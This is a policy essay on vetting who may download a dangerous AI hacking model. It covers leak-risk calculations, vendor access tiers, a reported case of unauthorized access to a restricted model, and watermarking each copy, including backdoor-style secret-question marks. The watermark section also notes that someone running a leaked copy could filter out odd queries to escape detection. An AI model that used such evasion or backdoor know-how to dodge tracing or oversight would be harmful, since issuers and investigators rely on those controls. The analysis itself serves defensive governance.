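Many sellers of synthetic DNA belong to an industry consortium with a common protocol for screening orders and customers. Gammack, an executive at one such company, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a seller that skips it may win the customer. An earlier federal framework also let each seller choose its own screening software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation's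 *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) argues that letting sellers attest to their own compliance left dangerous gaps.

A repository such as Hugging Face could apply one decision about a user to components from many developers, and notice when a person refused by one developer applies to another. It is also well placed to restrict modified versions of a model that users upload. But a repository knows less than the developer about what each component can do, and its business depends on making downloads easy.

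An accredited third-party certifier has no component to sell. Americans for Responsible Innovation recommends that outside assessments of DNA sellers test how their screening performs under pressure, as well as checking their paperwork. The body that accredits a certifier could test it similarly, by submitting invented applicants with forged papers and publishing how many got through. This matters most if several certifiers compete for fees, because applicants will prefer whichever is cheapest and quickest to approve them. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, recommends expanding the third-party screening industry in the United States, but also lists regulatory capture, where an industry gains too much influence over its regulator, among the main policy challenges.

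Only a state can draw on criminal records and intelligence, demand entry to a building and prosecute people who lie. The pathogen rules allow officials to refuse a person whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of involvement with terrorism. But a state may favour its own agencies and companies, or want a hacking model for its own attacks. Its authority also mostly ends at its borders.

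The newest American rules on synthetic DNA have several of these limits. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, describes a policy of 5 November 2026 that requires federally funded researchers to buy from officially approved suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed it but pointed out that it covers only federally funded researchers. It also requires screening only for sequences of at least 50 base pairs, so a buyer could order shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether the standards agency responsible for most of the work would get enough money.

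NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to extend the requirement to everyone else. A January 2026 bill would require sellers to screen all orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

Certifiers of AI users would leave a similar gap if they did not share information. An applicant refused by one could try another, or use several to collect components that are harmless separately but dangerous together. A shared register of refusals and approved components would close the gap, but it could also spread one certifier's mistake to all the others. Each entry would therefore need a reason and an expiry date, and a successful appeal would have to remove the entry for every certifier.

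It is probably best to divide the work, as the pathogen programme does. In that programme, the FBI searches records, two federal departments make the decisions and conduct inspections, and a Responsible Official supervises each site. For the hacking model, the state could search criminal records and sanctions lists, while an accredited body checks identity, purpose and security and decides who qualifies. The developer would issue the copies. It could decline to supply someone for a published reason, but could not supply anyone the certifier had refused. Ovadya and Whittlestone make a related suggestion, that outside bodies managing standard release practices could reduce misuse without concentrating power in a few research groups. The drawback of dividing the work is delay, since an applicant may have to satisfy three organisations.

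### How many users should receive a copy?

Two calculations with invented numbers illustrate what vetting can achieve. In the first, 10,000 people apply, 10 of them malicious. The certifier catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of the others.

The check stops nine of the ten malicious applicants. It also refuses 2% of the 9,990 legitimate applicants, or about 200 people. Because malicious applicants are so rare, about 96% of the people refused are innocent, even though the check is fairly accurate. A stricter check might catch 99% of malicious applicants and wrongly refuse 10% of legitimate ones. On average, it would admit one malicious user in every ten such rounds, but it would turn away about 1,000 legitimate people in each round.

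The 90% figure also applies only to a single attempt. If refused applicants can reapply under new names and each attempt is independent, a malicious person who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting in (1 − 0.9^10). Good identity proofing is valuable partly because it helps reviewers recognise repeat applicants.

No certifier would know what share of dangerous applicants it catches. The pathogen programme refused 18 people in 2024 and granted 4,210 approvals, so it refused fewer than one in 200, but these figures don't show how many dangerous people it approved. Tests with invented applicants can measure how well a certifier detects forged papers, but not how well it detects a real researcher with a hidden motive.

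As a second illustration, suppose 200 recipients each have a 0.5% chance of leaking their copy in a given year, through theft, carelessness or intent, and that these chances are independent. Each recipient then has a 99.5% chance of not leaking, so the chance that none of them leaks is 0.995^200, or about 37%. The chance of at least one leak in a year is therefore about 63%.

| Recipients | Chance of at least one leak in a year | In three years |
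|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 26% |
| 50 | 22% | 53% |
| 200 | 63% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99% | more than 99.9% |

Real leaks would not be fully independent, because if many laboratories use the same server software, one flaw could expose dozens of copies at once. For the same average risk per laboratory, this makes a year without any leak more likely but a bad year worse. The distinction matters little if even one leak of a component is too many.

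Better security helps, but it has to be much better for a large group. To bring the yearly chance of a leak among 200 recipients down to 10%, each recipient's chance of leaking would have to fall to about 0.05% a year, a tenth of the 0.5% in the illustration. At 0.5%, the certifier could approve at most 21 recipients and stay within 10%.

Together, the illustrations imply about 49 leaks a year if all 9,791 applicants who passed the first check received a copy and each had a 0.5% yearly chance of leaking it. Only one of the recipients is malicious, so nearly all the leaks would come from people whom the certifier was right to trust. Issuing fewer copies would therefore reduce leaks far more than stricter vetting of intent, which would hardly change the total.

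A certifier can therefore be fairly generous with trusted status but much stricter about copies. It could approve thousands of people but allow downloads only for specific projects that cannot use hosted access, and require deletion when each project ends. Several small laboratories could also share one copy in a secure room. More people would then have access to each copy, which raises the risk per copy, but the certifier would have fewer sites to inspect and could inspect them properly.

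With 200 recipients, the assessors should expect the hacking model to leak within a year or two. If that is too soon, they should cut the number of recipients sharply.

### Unfair refusals

The 200 legitimate people refused in the first illustration would probably not be a random sample. A certifier can easily verify someone at a large university with a compliance office, but has more difficulty verifying an independent researcher, a small company or an applicant from a country whose records it cannot search.

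The pathogen rules show how such differences arise. Government agencies and accredited public universities are exempt from the security check on the institution itself, while private institutions must pass it. Waiting is also easier for an organisation with other work to do. The programme reviewed 15 new applications in 2024, two of which dated from 2019. It approved one of those two, and the applicant withdrew the other. Model weights would probably no longer be useful after a five-year wait.

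Most of the 18 people refused in 2024 failed because of their legal history or status. Seven were in the United States unlawfully and six had been convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. Three were unlawful drug users, one was under indictment, and one had been found mentally unfit by a court or similar authority. Applicants can look up clear categories like these and correct a mistaken record. But none of the categories measures whether somebody intends to misuse a pathogen, and an AI certifier would need a reason to copy them.

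Independent researchers need a route that does not depend on having an employer. The pathogen rules let an individual register and act as their own Responsible Official, though that person still needs a secure place to work. Sponsorship may be more practical. Under the same rules, an approved person can ask for their status to be shared with another registered institution for a fixed period, so that they can work there as a visitor. An established laboratory could likewise sponsor an independent researcher to use the hacking model on its own server, so the issuer would not have to release another copy. The laboratory would be responsible for the researcher's conduct. Sponsorship should not be the only route, because few laboratories would sponsor someone who wants to investigate the laboratory's own mistakes.

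Fast-track rules can also favour insiders. The pathogen programme may speed up a person's check for a public health emergency, for national security, or for a short visit by "a prominent researcher". A certifier for AI components could drop the last reason and base the decision only on how urgent the work is.

Applicants from disfavoured countries face two separate obstacles. Sanctions law may forbid the certifier to supply them whatever their merits, and an appeal cannot change the law. In other cases the certifier may be unable to confirm what they say. American export-control officials visit some foreign buyers to check who will use controlled goods and for what, and they keep separate lists of companies they could not verify and companies they consider a threat. A certifier should make the same distinction. An applicant who is told "We could not confirm your employer", rather than given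 a general refusal, can solve the problem with more documents, a local inspector or a sponsor.

Published criteria would help all these applicants see what to prepare and point to any rule the certifier had misapplied. The certifier can keep some of its methods for spotting forgeries private, since impostors also read the criteria. It should also publish waiting times and refusal rates by country and type of institution, so that outsiders can notice patterns that no single applicant would see.

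Appeals are necessary, but they let in some malicious applicants. Suppose everyone refused in the first illustration appeals, and the reviewers clear 90% of the legitimate applicants and, by mistake, 10% of the malicious ones. The number of legitimate people shut out falls from 200 to 20, while the expected number of malicious users admitted rises from 1 to 1.9. That is worthwhile if trusted status only gives hosted access, but more doubtful if every approved person receives the weights. In practice, many people would not appeal. Only four of the 18 people refused by the pathogen programme in 2024 appealed, and none succeeded. The original decisions may all have been correct, but a certifier with the same record should have someone outside the organisation review a sample of its refusals, including those that nobody appealed.

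## What have vetted-access programmes for AI shown so far?

AI companies already vet some of their users, but no programme described here both vets users thoroughly and lets them download the model. On Hugging Face, publishers can require people to request access before downloading a model, but the standard request collects little more than an email address. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began verifying people's identities before letting them use powerful models with fewer safeguards for security work. These two programmes provide hosted access, so approved users never receive the weights, but they are the best evidence so far of what it takes to vet thousands of applicants for a dangerous AI system.

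### Gated downloads on Hugging Face

A gated repository is one whose files people can download only after requesting access. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, a user logs in, opens the model's page and agrees to share a username and email address with the publisher. By default the site approves every request automatically, so the user can download the files at once. A publisher can instead switch to manual approval and decide each request individually.

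The publisher can also ask for details such as the applicant's company, country and intended use, and can require a promise. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* gives the example of a promise not to try to identify the people in a dataset. But the standard process doesn't check whether the answers are true. Under automatic approval, someone who falsely names a famous university as their employer gets the same files as someone who works there. The site can exclude users in the European Union, but it determines location by internet address, which a user can disguise with a cheap commercial service.

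The publisher can download a list of everyone who has requested access. Each entry contains a username, the name on the account, an email address, the status of the request, and the times of the request and the decision. The list doesn't record whether the person went on to download the model, or where they keep it. If a copy leaked, the publisher would start with this list but couldn't use the copy to narrow it, because everyone downloads the same files.

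Publishers can vet applicants more strictly outside Hugging Face. When Meta first released its Llama 2 models, people applied on Meta's own website. A publisher can collect Hugging Face usernames in a separate application, then use a script to approve the applicants who pass. A certifier could work the same way, so most of the software for controlling the download already exists. Hugging Face grants access only to individual accounts, not to whole organisations, which suits a certifier that wants a named person responsible for each copy.

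Manual approval takes time, and some applicants go around it. Meta warns in *Hugging Face*, its guide to getting Llama models from that site, that its review can take up to a few days. One user who had waited longer asked for help in *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum. The reply suggested finding a copy that someone else had uploaded without a gate. Iofinova and colleagues want repositories to close this loophole. It matters little for models that Meta wants people to use, but a single ungated copy of a hazardous model would defeat the restriction.

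A rejected applicant cannot apply again unless the publisher resets the request. The publisher may give a reason of up to 200 characters, but does not have to. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, hallowheart appealed by posting a public message on the model's page, stating a university affiliation and a research purpose. Hugging Face leaves such decisions to publishers, according to a reply in the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*.

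Organisations with a paid subscription can put several models and datasets behind one gate. Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* explains that a single approval then covers everything in the collection, including items the organisation adds later. This is convenient for ordinary research but would be a mistake for hazardous components, because somebody approved for a mild item would automatically get access to any more dangerous one added later.

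### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

Hosted programmes let a developer judge a person and their requests together. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code. That person may want to repair the code or attack someone who runs it. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests and uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to look for signs of suspicious activity. These measures also obstruct honest security researchers because many requests are ambiguous.

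Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI launched in February 2026, uses information about the user to settle some ambiguous cases. Individuals verify their identity on a website, and companies apply through an OpenAI representative. Approved users get fewer refusals, but they still may not use the models to steal data, create or deploy malicious software, or test systems without permission.

In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with new higher tiers for people willing to provide more evidence that they defend computer systems. Users in the highest tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security tasks and able to check programs for malicious behaviour without their source code. OpenAI offered it first to a limited group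 of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

OpenAI warned that users of its more permissive models might not be able to have zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no record of a customer's prompts and answers. It was particularly concerned about customers who reach its models through another company's platform, where OpenAI may know less about who they are and what they are doing. OpenAI therefore wanted both to vet users and to see how they used the model after approval.

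In May, OpenAI introduced its next specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a smaller group. It limited access to people who defend critical infrastructure and promised stronger verification and monitoring, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. An updated version in June scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. This small gap suggests that approved users gained more from fewer refusals than from extra ability.

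OpenAI wants to base access on objective criteria and automate more of the checks, partly because it does not think anyone should centrally decide who may defend themselves. Automation makes it possible to approve thousands of people, and published criteria help applicants from small organisations. But an identity check establishes only who somebody is. The programme's growth shows that OpenAI can process many applications, but not that it approves the right people. OpenAI did not publish a refusal rate in either announcement, or a count of approved users it had caught misusing a model.

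### Project Glasswing and the uninvited users

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave roughly 50 organisations hosted access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. The aim was to let them prepare their defences, according to Nolan's *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026). By early June, Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations, which had to meet its security requirements, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic said it could not yet release the model widely because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built strong and precise enough safeguards.

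A small group that was not on the list reportedly gained access to Mythos on the first day. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes people in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, who guessed the model's web address. According to Bloomberg's reporting, summarised by Fortune (2026) on 23 April, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group based its guess on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models. Bloomberg reported that the group had used Mythos continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected.

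These reports describe people using the model, not taking its weights. The weak point was a contractor, whose staff could reach the model without being customers. The reports don't suggest that Anthropic had approved the wrong organisation. About two weeks of reported use is a long time for a model with so few permitted users. Records of use help only if somebody checks them for unauthorised users.

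By Anthropic's count, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and its own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the vulnerabilities were critical or high severity. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because its survey covered only some partners. But ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) points out that the survey drew on just 33 reports and that partners classified their findings in different ways. The count also doesn't measure how many of the flaws the partners repaired, or how many they would have found with a public model. Still, even a fraction of that number would be a good reason to give defenders early access.

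### The government's customer lists

In June 2026 the US government began to influence which customers could use hosted models. President Trump had signed an order on 2 June telling agencies to design a framework for government access to powerful models before their release. Officials intervened in two releases before that framework existed.

The first case concerned Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a public version of the same model, with safeguards that passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to a less capable model. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone.

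Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It said the method had exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

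Two weeks later, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter described in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Glasswing earlier that month. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the permission covered roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide a few days later, after the government relaxed its controls, according to Fortune (2026).

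In the second case, two White House offices asked rather than ordered OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June with a preview for around 20 companies.

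Accounts differ slightly on how much control the government had. OpenAI wrote that its partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean only that it kept officials informed. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that customers needed government clearance. In practice, OpenAI submitted names and officials gave feedback. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept good tools from the people who needed them, including defenders. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions by 8 July, after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the model.

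These lists show that a government can join in vetting quickly, and both restrictions ended within a few weeks. But TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* noted that the government's criteria for GPT-5.6 customers were unclear. OpenAI did not disclose who the customers were either. Outsiders therefore could not check whether officials had favoured particular companies. According to Roytburg and Nolan, Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the United States now had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Other critics objected that companies left off the list had no way to appeal. The pathogen programme avoids most of these problems with published grounds for refusal, fixed deadlines for appeals and annual statistics.

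Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access lets AI developers help decide which defenders can use the best tools. Selective access is a security measure, but it also gives the chosen firms a commercial advantage, since a security firm with Mythos may win contracts from one without it.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic combined Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams a single level of reduced safeguards on less powerful models. The new programme has three tiers, which offer the same models with different safeguards. The models include Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and by early December Anthropic had added Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the conditions.

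| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences, and developing tools for them | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
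| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at times of high demand | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work.

Red Team Access requires evidence that the organisation already tests systems professionally or has a team that does. An established testing firm can supply any one of several proofs, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year and have public information about its services. It also needs two testers with professional certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can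 check independently, such as a public register, and usually does not accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

The US government takes part in reviewing every application for Specialized Access, the top tier. Applicants must show that they have permission to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Operating a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, because Anthropic expects most such companies to need only Defense Access. Existing Glasswing members move into the top tier without a new review for the models they already use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*.

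Anthropic leaves much of the checking of individual users to their organisations. For the two higher tiers, an organisation attests that it carries out background checks and uses devices it controls. It can add members of the named team without a new application. The pathogen programme is stricter because the FBI checks everyone who will have access.

Anthropic can enforce some conditions itself because it runs the service. An approved team's workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. If an organisation in either of the higher tiers exceeds its limit on users in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose their special access until it is back within the limit. Every administrator counts towards that limit, much as the pathogen rule treats anyone who could obtain the material as having access to it.

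Anthropic also requires data retention so that it can look for misuse, except for organisations that already have an exemption for its most powerful models. It plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. Companies that want to use Claude to serve their customers need separate approval for each service or product. Approved arrangements do not let customers prompt the model or see its raw output, so a trusted user cannot simply resell access.

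A refused applicant can reapply after seven days. The short wait helps honest applicants who sent weak evidence, and the identity check makes it harder to keep reapplying under new names. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### What the Opus 5.5 test measured

Anthropic tested how much each tier's safeguards would let a user do. It used CyScenarioBench, a set of 10 tasks in which a model must plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each task five times under each set of safeguards, for a total of 50 trials per set.

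For users without access to the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34 (68%). ETV Bharat reports almost the same success rate, 67.6%, with no safeguards.

The test measured the safeguards in each tier, not the accuracy of the vetting. Anthropic could run all the trials without assessing an applicant, so the results would be the same even if a tenth of its Red Team users were criminals. Measuring the vetting would take a separate test, such as one using the invented applicants described earlier.

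The results show how much depends on the vetting in each tier. A criminal who obtained Defense Access would usually be blocked when attempting a complete attack. One who obtained Red Team Access would almost never be blocked on tasks like these, although Anthropic still blocks some actions in that tier, such as deploying ransomware. It therefore makes sense to require stricter evidence from applicants for Red Team Access. If Anthropic approved one by mistake, it would depend mainly on noticing the misuse and cutting the user off.

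Ten tasks are a small sample, and the five attempts at each task are not independent. All four successes under Defense Access could have come from one task that the safeguards handle badly. A trial may also have given the user something useful before it was blocked. The tasks were attacks, so the results provide little evidence of how often Defense Access interrupts legitimate work, which Anthropic acknowledges still happens.

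### Applying the lessons to downloads

A certifier for downloads could reuse much of Anthropic's application process. The six-person laboratory that protects hospitals could probably prove that it had existed for a year, employed two certified testers and had a client willing to confirm its work. None of this evidence depends on where the model runs. Separate routes for large and small firms would also reduce unfair refusals, and a cap on named users would limit how many people could access each copy.

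Quick approval is harder to justify for a download. Anthropic can aim to approve defenders in two days because its safeguards still stop most attacks, it keeps records, and it can withdraw access. A laboratory that has the weights can run them without filters or records. Anyone approved for a download would therefore have at least the abilities that Opus 5.5 showed without safeguards, and could try to increase them by fine-tuning. A certifier would need evidence closer to the standard for Red Team or Specialized Access, even if the applicant planned only defensive work.

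For the same reason, a certifier could not give three groups the same weights with three levels of safeguards. It could issue a weaker model to most laboratories and the full one to a few, but each group would control whatever it received. It could also require laboratories to log their use and send in the records, but a dishonest laboratory could hide some of its use by running a second copy on another machine.

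After the June order, Anthropic could suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every customer because it controlled access to them, but the same order for a downloadable model would reliably have stopped only new downloads.

The reported access to Mythos Preview is a more serious warning for downloads than for hosted models. A developer can shut out uninvited users it discovers on its servers, but anyone who reaches a download server may need only one visit to take the weights. An issuer would therefore have to vet its own staff and contractors at least as carefully as its customers. If somebody copied the original file before the issuer marked it, investigators would have no recipient to trace.

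A certifier could still use hosted access to learn about applicants before giving them a copy. It might require six months of hosted use, then check whether the applicant laboratory had stayed within its stated purpose, protected its credentials and kept its list of users up to date. This would expose some careless applicants and some who made prohibited requests, but not a thief who followed the rules for six months to get the file.

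## How can each downloaded copy carry its recipient's watermark?

Suppose the certifier has approved all 200 laboratories that want the hacking model. The issuer needs 200 copies that work equally well and that it can tell apart after a leak. It generates a secret code for each laboratory, embeds the code in that laboratory's copy, and records the pairing in a register before sending the file. If a suspect model appears, investigators extract a code from it and look for the closest match in the register.

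### Codes and the register

If the issuer numbered the copies in order, one misread bit could lead investigators to suspect the wrong laboratory. For example, 137 is 10001001 in eight bits, and misreading the last bit gives 10001000, which is 136. Long random codes are safer. Two random 256-bit codes differ in about 128 places, so even with a few misread bits, the right laboratory's code is still the closest match by a wide margin.

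The issuer should extract the watermark code from each finished copy and repeat the copy's performance tests before sending it, because the issuer can't correct a faulty copy once somebody has downloaded it.

The issuer has to protect the codes, the secret key that reads them, and the unmarked original model. Someone who stole the key could read the marks, and might be able to erase one or write another laboratory's code into a file. The issuer could keep the key on a machine with no internet connection and require two people to use it. It could also leave a sealed, dated copy of the register with the certifier, so that nobody can change an entry unnoticed after a leak.

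How investigators extract a watermark depends on their access to the leaked copy. If they have the file, they can inspect its weights, which researchers call white-box detection. If the model runs on somebody else's server, they can only send it queries and study the answers, which is black-box detection.

### Writing a code into the weights

In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Uchida, Nagai and colleagues introduced the white-box method that most later work builds on. They believed they were the first to watermark a neural network. Their main concern was ownership, but they noted that an owner could also embed a different watermark in each copy to identify its recipient.

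The watermarking method starts with one layer of the model. In the paper's image classifier, a layer consists of many filters, which are small blocks of weights. Somebody could reorder the filters without changing what the network computes, so the method averages them into a single list of numbers, w, that does not depend on their order.

The secret key is a table of numbers, X, with one row for each bit of the code and one column for each number in w. To extract a bit, investigators multiply each number in w by the number in the same place in that bit's row, then add up the results. The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative. In matrix notation, the sums for all the bits are Xw.

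Embedding happens during training. A model learns by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly it is doing. Uchida and colleagues add a second term to it:

total loss = task loss + λ × watermark loss

The constant λ, which they set to 0.01, controls how much the watermark counts. To calculate the watermark loss, they first convert each score s into a number y between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s). A score of zero gives 0.5, a large positive score gives almost 1, and a large negative score gives almost 0. If b is the bit they want, the loss is:

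watermark loss = −Σ [b log y + (1 − b) log(1 − y)]

The sum runs over all the bits. Only the first part counts when b is 1, and only the second when b is 0. In both cases, the part that counts shrinks as y approaches b. Training therefore pushes σ(Xw) towards the chosen code by changing only the model's weights, while X stays fixed.

### An example with three weights

Take w = (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) and a key with two rows, (1, 2, −1) and (−1, 1, 2). The scores are:

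- 1 × 0.2 + 2 × (−0.1) − 1 × 0.4 = −0.4
- −1 × 0.2 + 1 × (−0.1) + 2 × 0.4 = 0.5

The bits are 0 and 1. Suppose the recipient's code is 1 and 1, so the first score has to rise above zero. Adding 0.1 times the first row to w gives (0.3, 0.1, 0.3). The scores are now 0.2 and 0.4, so the bits are 1 and 1. The watermark loss falls from about 1.39 to 1.11 (using natural logarithms), and further training would push both scores higher.

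The first score rose by 0.6 because a tenth of the row was added to the weights, and the row's entries, each multiplied by itself, sum to 6. The second score fell by 0.1 because the two rows overlap slightly. With only three weights, setting one bit easily disturbs another. With hundreds of weights and random rows, the overlaps are small compared with the effect of each row on its own bit, so the weights can carry many bits.

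The unmarked weights also produced a code, 0 and 1. Any model will produce one, marked or not, so an extracted code is informative only if it closely matches an entry in the register.

### What the 2017 experiments found

Uchida and colleagues trained a classifier to sort small photographs into ten classes. It got 8.04% of the test images wrong without a watermark and 7.97% wrong with a 256-bit watermark, so the watermark did not measurably reduce accuracy.

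This result used a key of random numbers, which spreads every bit across all the numbers in w. Storing each bit in a single number, or in the difference between two, raised errors slightly, to 8.21% and 8.37% respectively, and gave the weights an unusual distribution that could alert a recipient to the mark.

The number of bits a layer can hold is limited. When Uchida and colleagues put 2,048 bits into a layer where w had 1,152 numbers, the error rate rose to 8.93%. They advise using fewer bits than there are weights available, but according to *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021), the method can hold more. Some longer codes do fit, but not all of them, and an issuer that draws codes at random needs every possible code to fit. The limit hardly matters with 200 laboratories, since 256 bits are plenty.

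Adding the code to a finished model without retraining it, as in the example with three weights, worked badly. When Uchida and colleagues changed the weights enough to set every bit correctly, the error rate rose to 10.57%. Smaller changes kept it to 8.52% but left about a third of the bits wrong. Fine-tuning worked much better because the model could recover its performance while it learned the code. The marked model had an error rate of 7.70%, against 7.66% for one fine-tuned without a mark. The issuer would therefore need a separate fine-tuning run for each of the 200 copies, which takes little compute for a small classifier but a lot for a large language model.

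### Secret questions with set answers

Investigators who can only query a model need a mark that affects its answers. In query-based methods, the issuer fine-tunes the model to give a predetermined answer to a secret question. Security researchers call this technique a backdoor when an attacker uses it.

For instance, the issuer could invent eight questions, such as "What did the harbourmaster of Ullen keep in the third drawer?", with two possible answers each. It would train half the copies to answer "a brass key" and the other half to answer "a tin whistle". Eight such questions are enough to give each of 200 copies a different combination of answers, and a few more would allow for mistakes. A model without the watermark would produce some other answer or none, and is very unlikely to give eight answers from the issuer's list.

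*EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) tested two existing query-based methods on four language models with seven or eight billion weights. The tests were designed to prove ownership, so they checked only whether a model carried the mark, not which recipient's copy it was. Unaltered marked models gave the set answers 90% to 100% of the time. The marks had little effect on scores across 16 benchmarks.

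Someone running a leaked copy could prevent investigators from testing it by filtering out strange-looking questions. One of the two methods uses strings of rare words. Xu and colleagues measured how odd these look using perplexity, which is higher for text that a language model predicts less well. The rare strings scored 1,048, against 48 for a set of ordinary instructions. The other method uses natural-sounding questions and scored 86, but fine-tuning destroyed its marks more easily.

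### Reading probabilities instead of text

EverTracer, proposed by Xu and colleagues, uses the difference between how a model treats text it has memorised and text it has never seen. It has no set answers.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. If the model has memorised a passage, the exact wording is much more probable than a slightly altered version. To create this effect, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 100 ordinary news texts, repeating them 10 or 20 times. They also trained a reference model on 1,000 other texts from the same source.

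To test a suspect model, they replace about 30% of the words in each of the 100 texts with similar ones and measure how far the probability the model assigns to the text drops. They then subtract the drop in the reference model, because rewording some passages makes them sound unnatural, which lowers their probability even in a model that hasn't memorised them. As an invented example, if the logarithm of the probability falls by 25 in the suspect model and by 8 in the reference model, the difference of 17 suggests memorisation.

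The test recognised 97 to 100 of the 100 texts in every marked model, with a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 5% of texts the model had not trained on. Because the queries are ordinary news, a filter is unlikely to block them. But the method works only if the suspect service reveals its probabilities, and many services return only text. One collection of news barely harmed the model's quality, while another noticeably lowered benchmark scores until Xu and colleagues adjusted the amount of training.

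EverTracer could probably be adapted to identify recipients by fine-tuning each laboratory's copy on a different set of 100 texts. For 200 laboratories, this would require 200 fine-tuning runs, and investigators would test a suspect model on all 20,000 texts. If the published results carried over, the test would flag nearly all of one laboratory's texts and about five of each other laboratory's. The EverTracer experiments did not test this adaptation.

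### Teaching each copy about people who don't exist

*KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) stores its watermark as knowledge about two invented families with six members in total. Each person has an occupation, a personality, habits (such as a preference for sausages) and relatives. The researchers turned these details into more than 300 short narratives and trained the model for 300 passes through the collection.

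The test gives a suspect model the first half of each family narrative and counts the word sequences that its continuation shares with the real ending. It does the same with control texts from outside the collection. The reported success rate is the chance that a randomly chosen family narrative scores higher than a randomly chosen control text. An unmarked model should score around 50%, and the one tested scored 55%. Marked versions of three different models all scored 100%, meaning that every family narrative outscored every control text, not that the models reproduced the endings perfectly.

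The relationships between the characters seem to matter. When Xu and colleagues trained a model on the same characters without their family ties, the success rate was only 62%.

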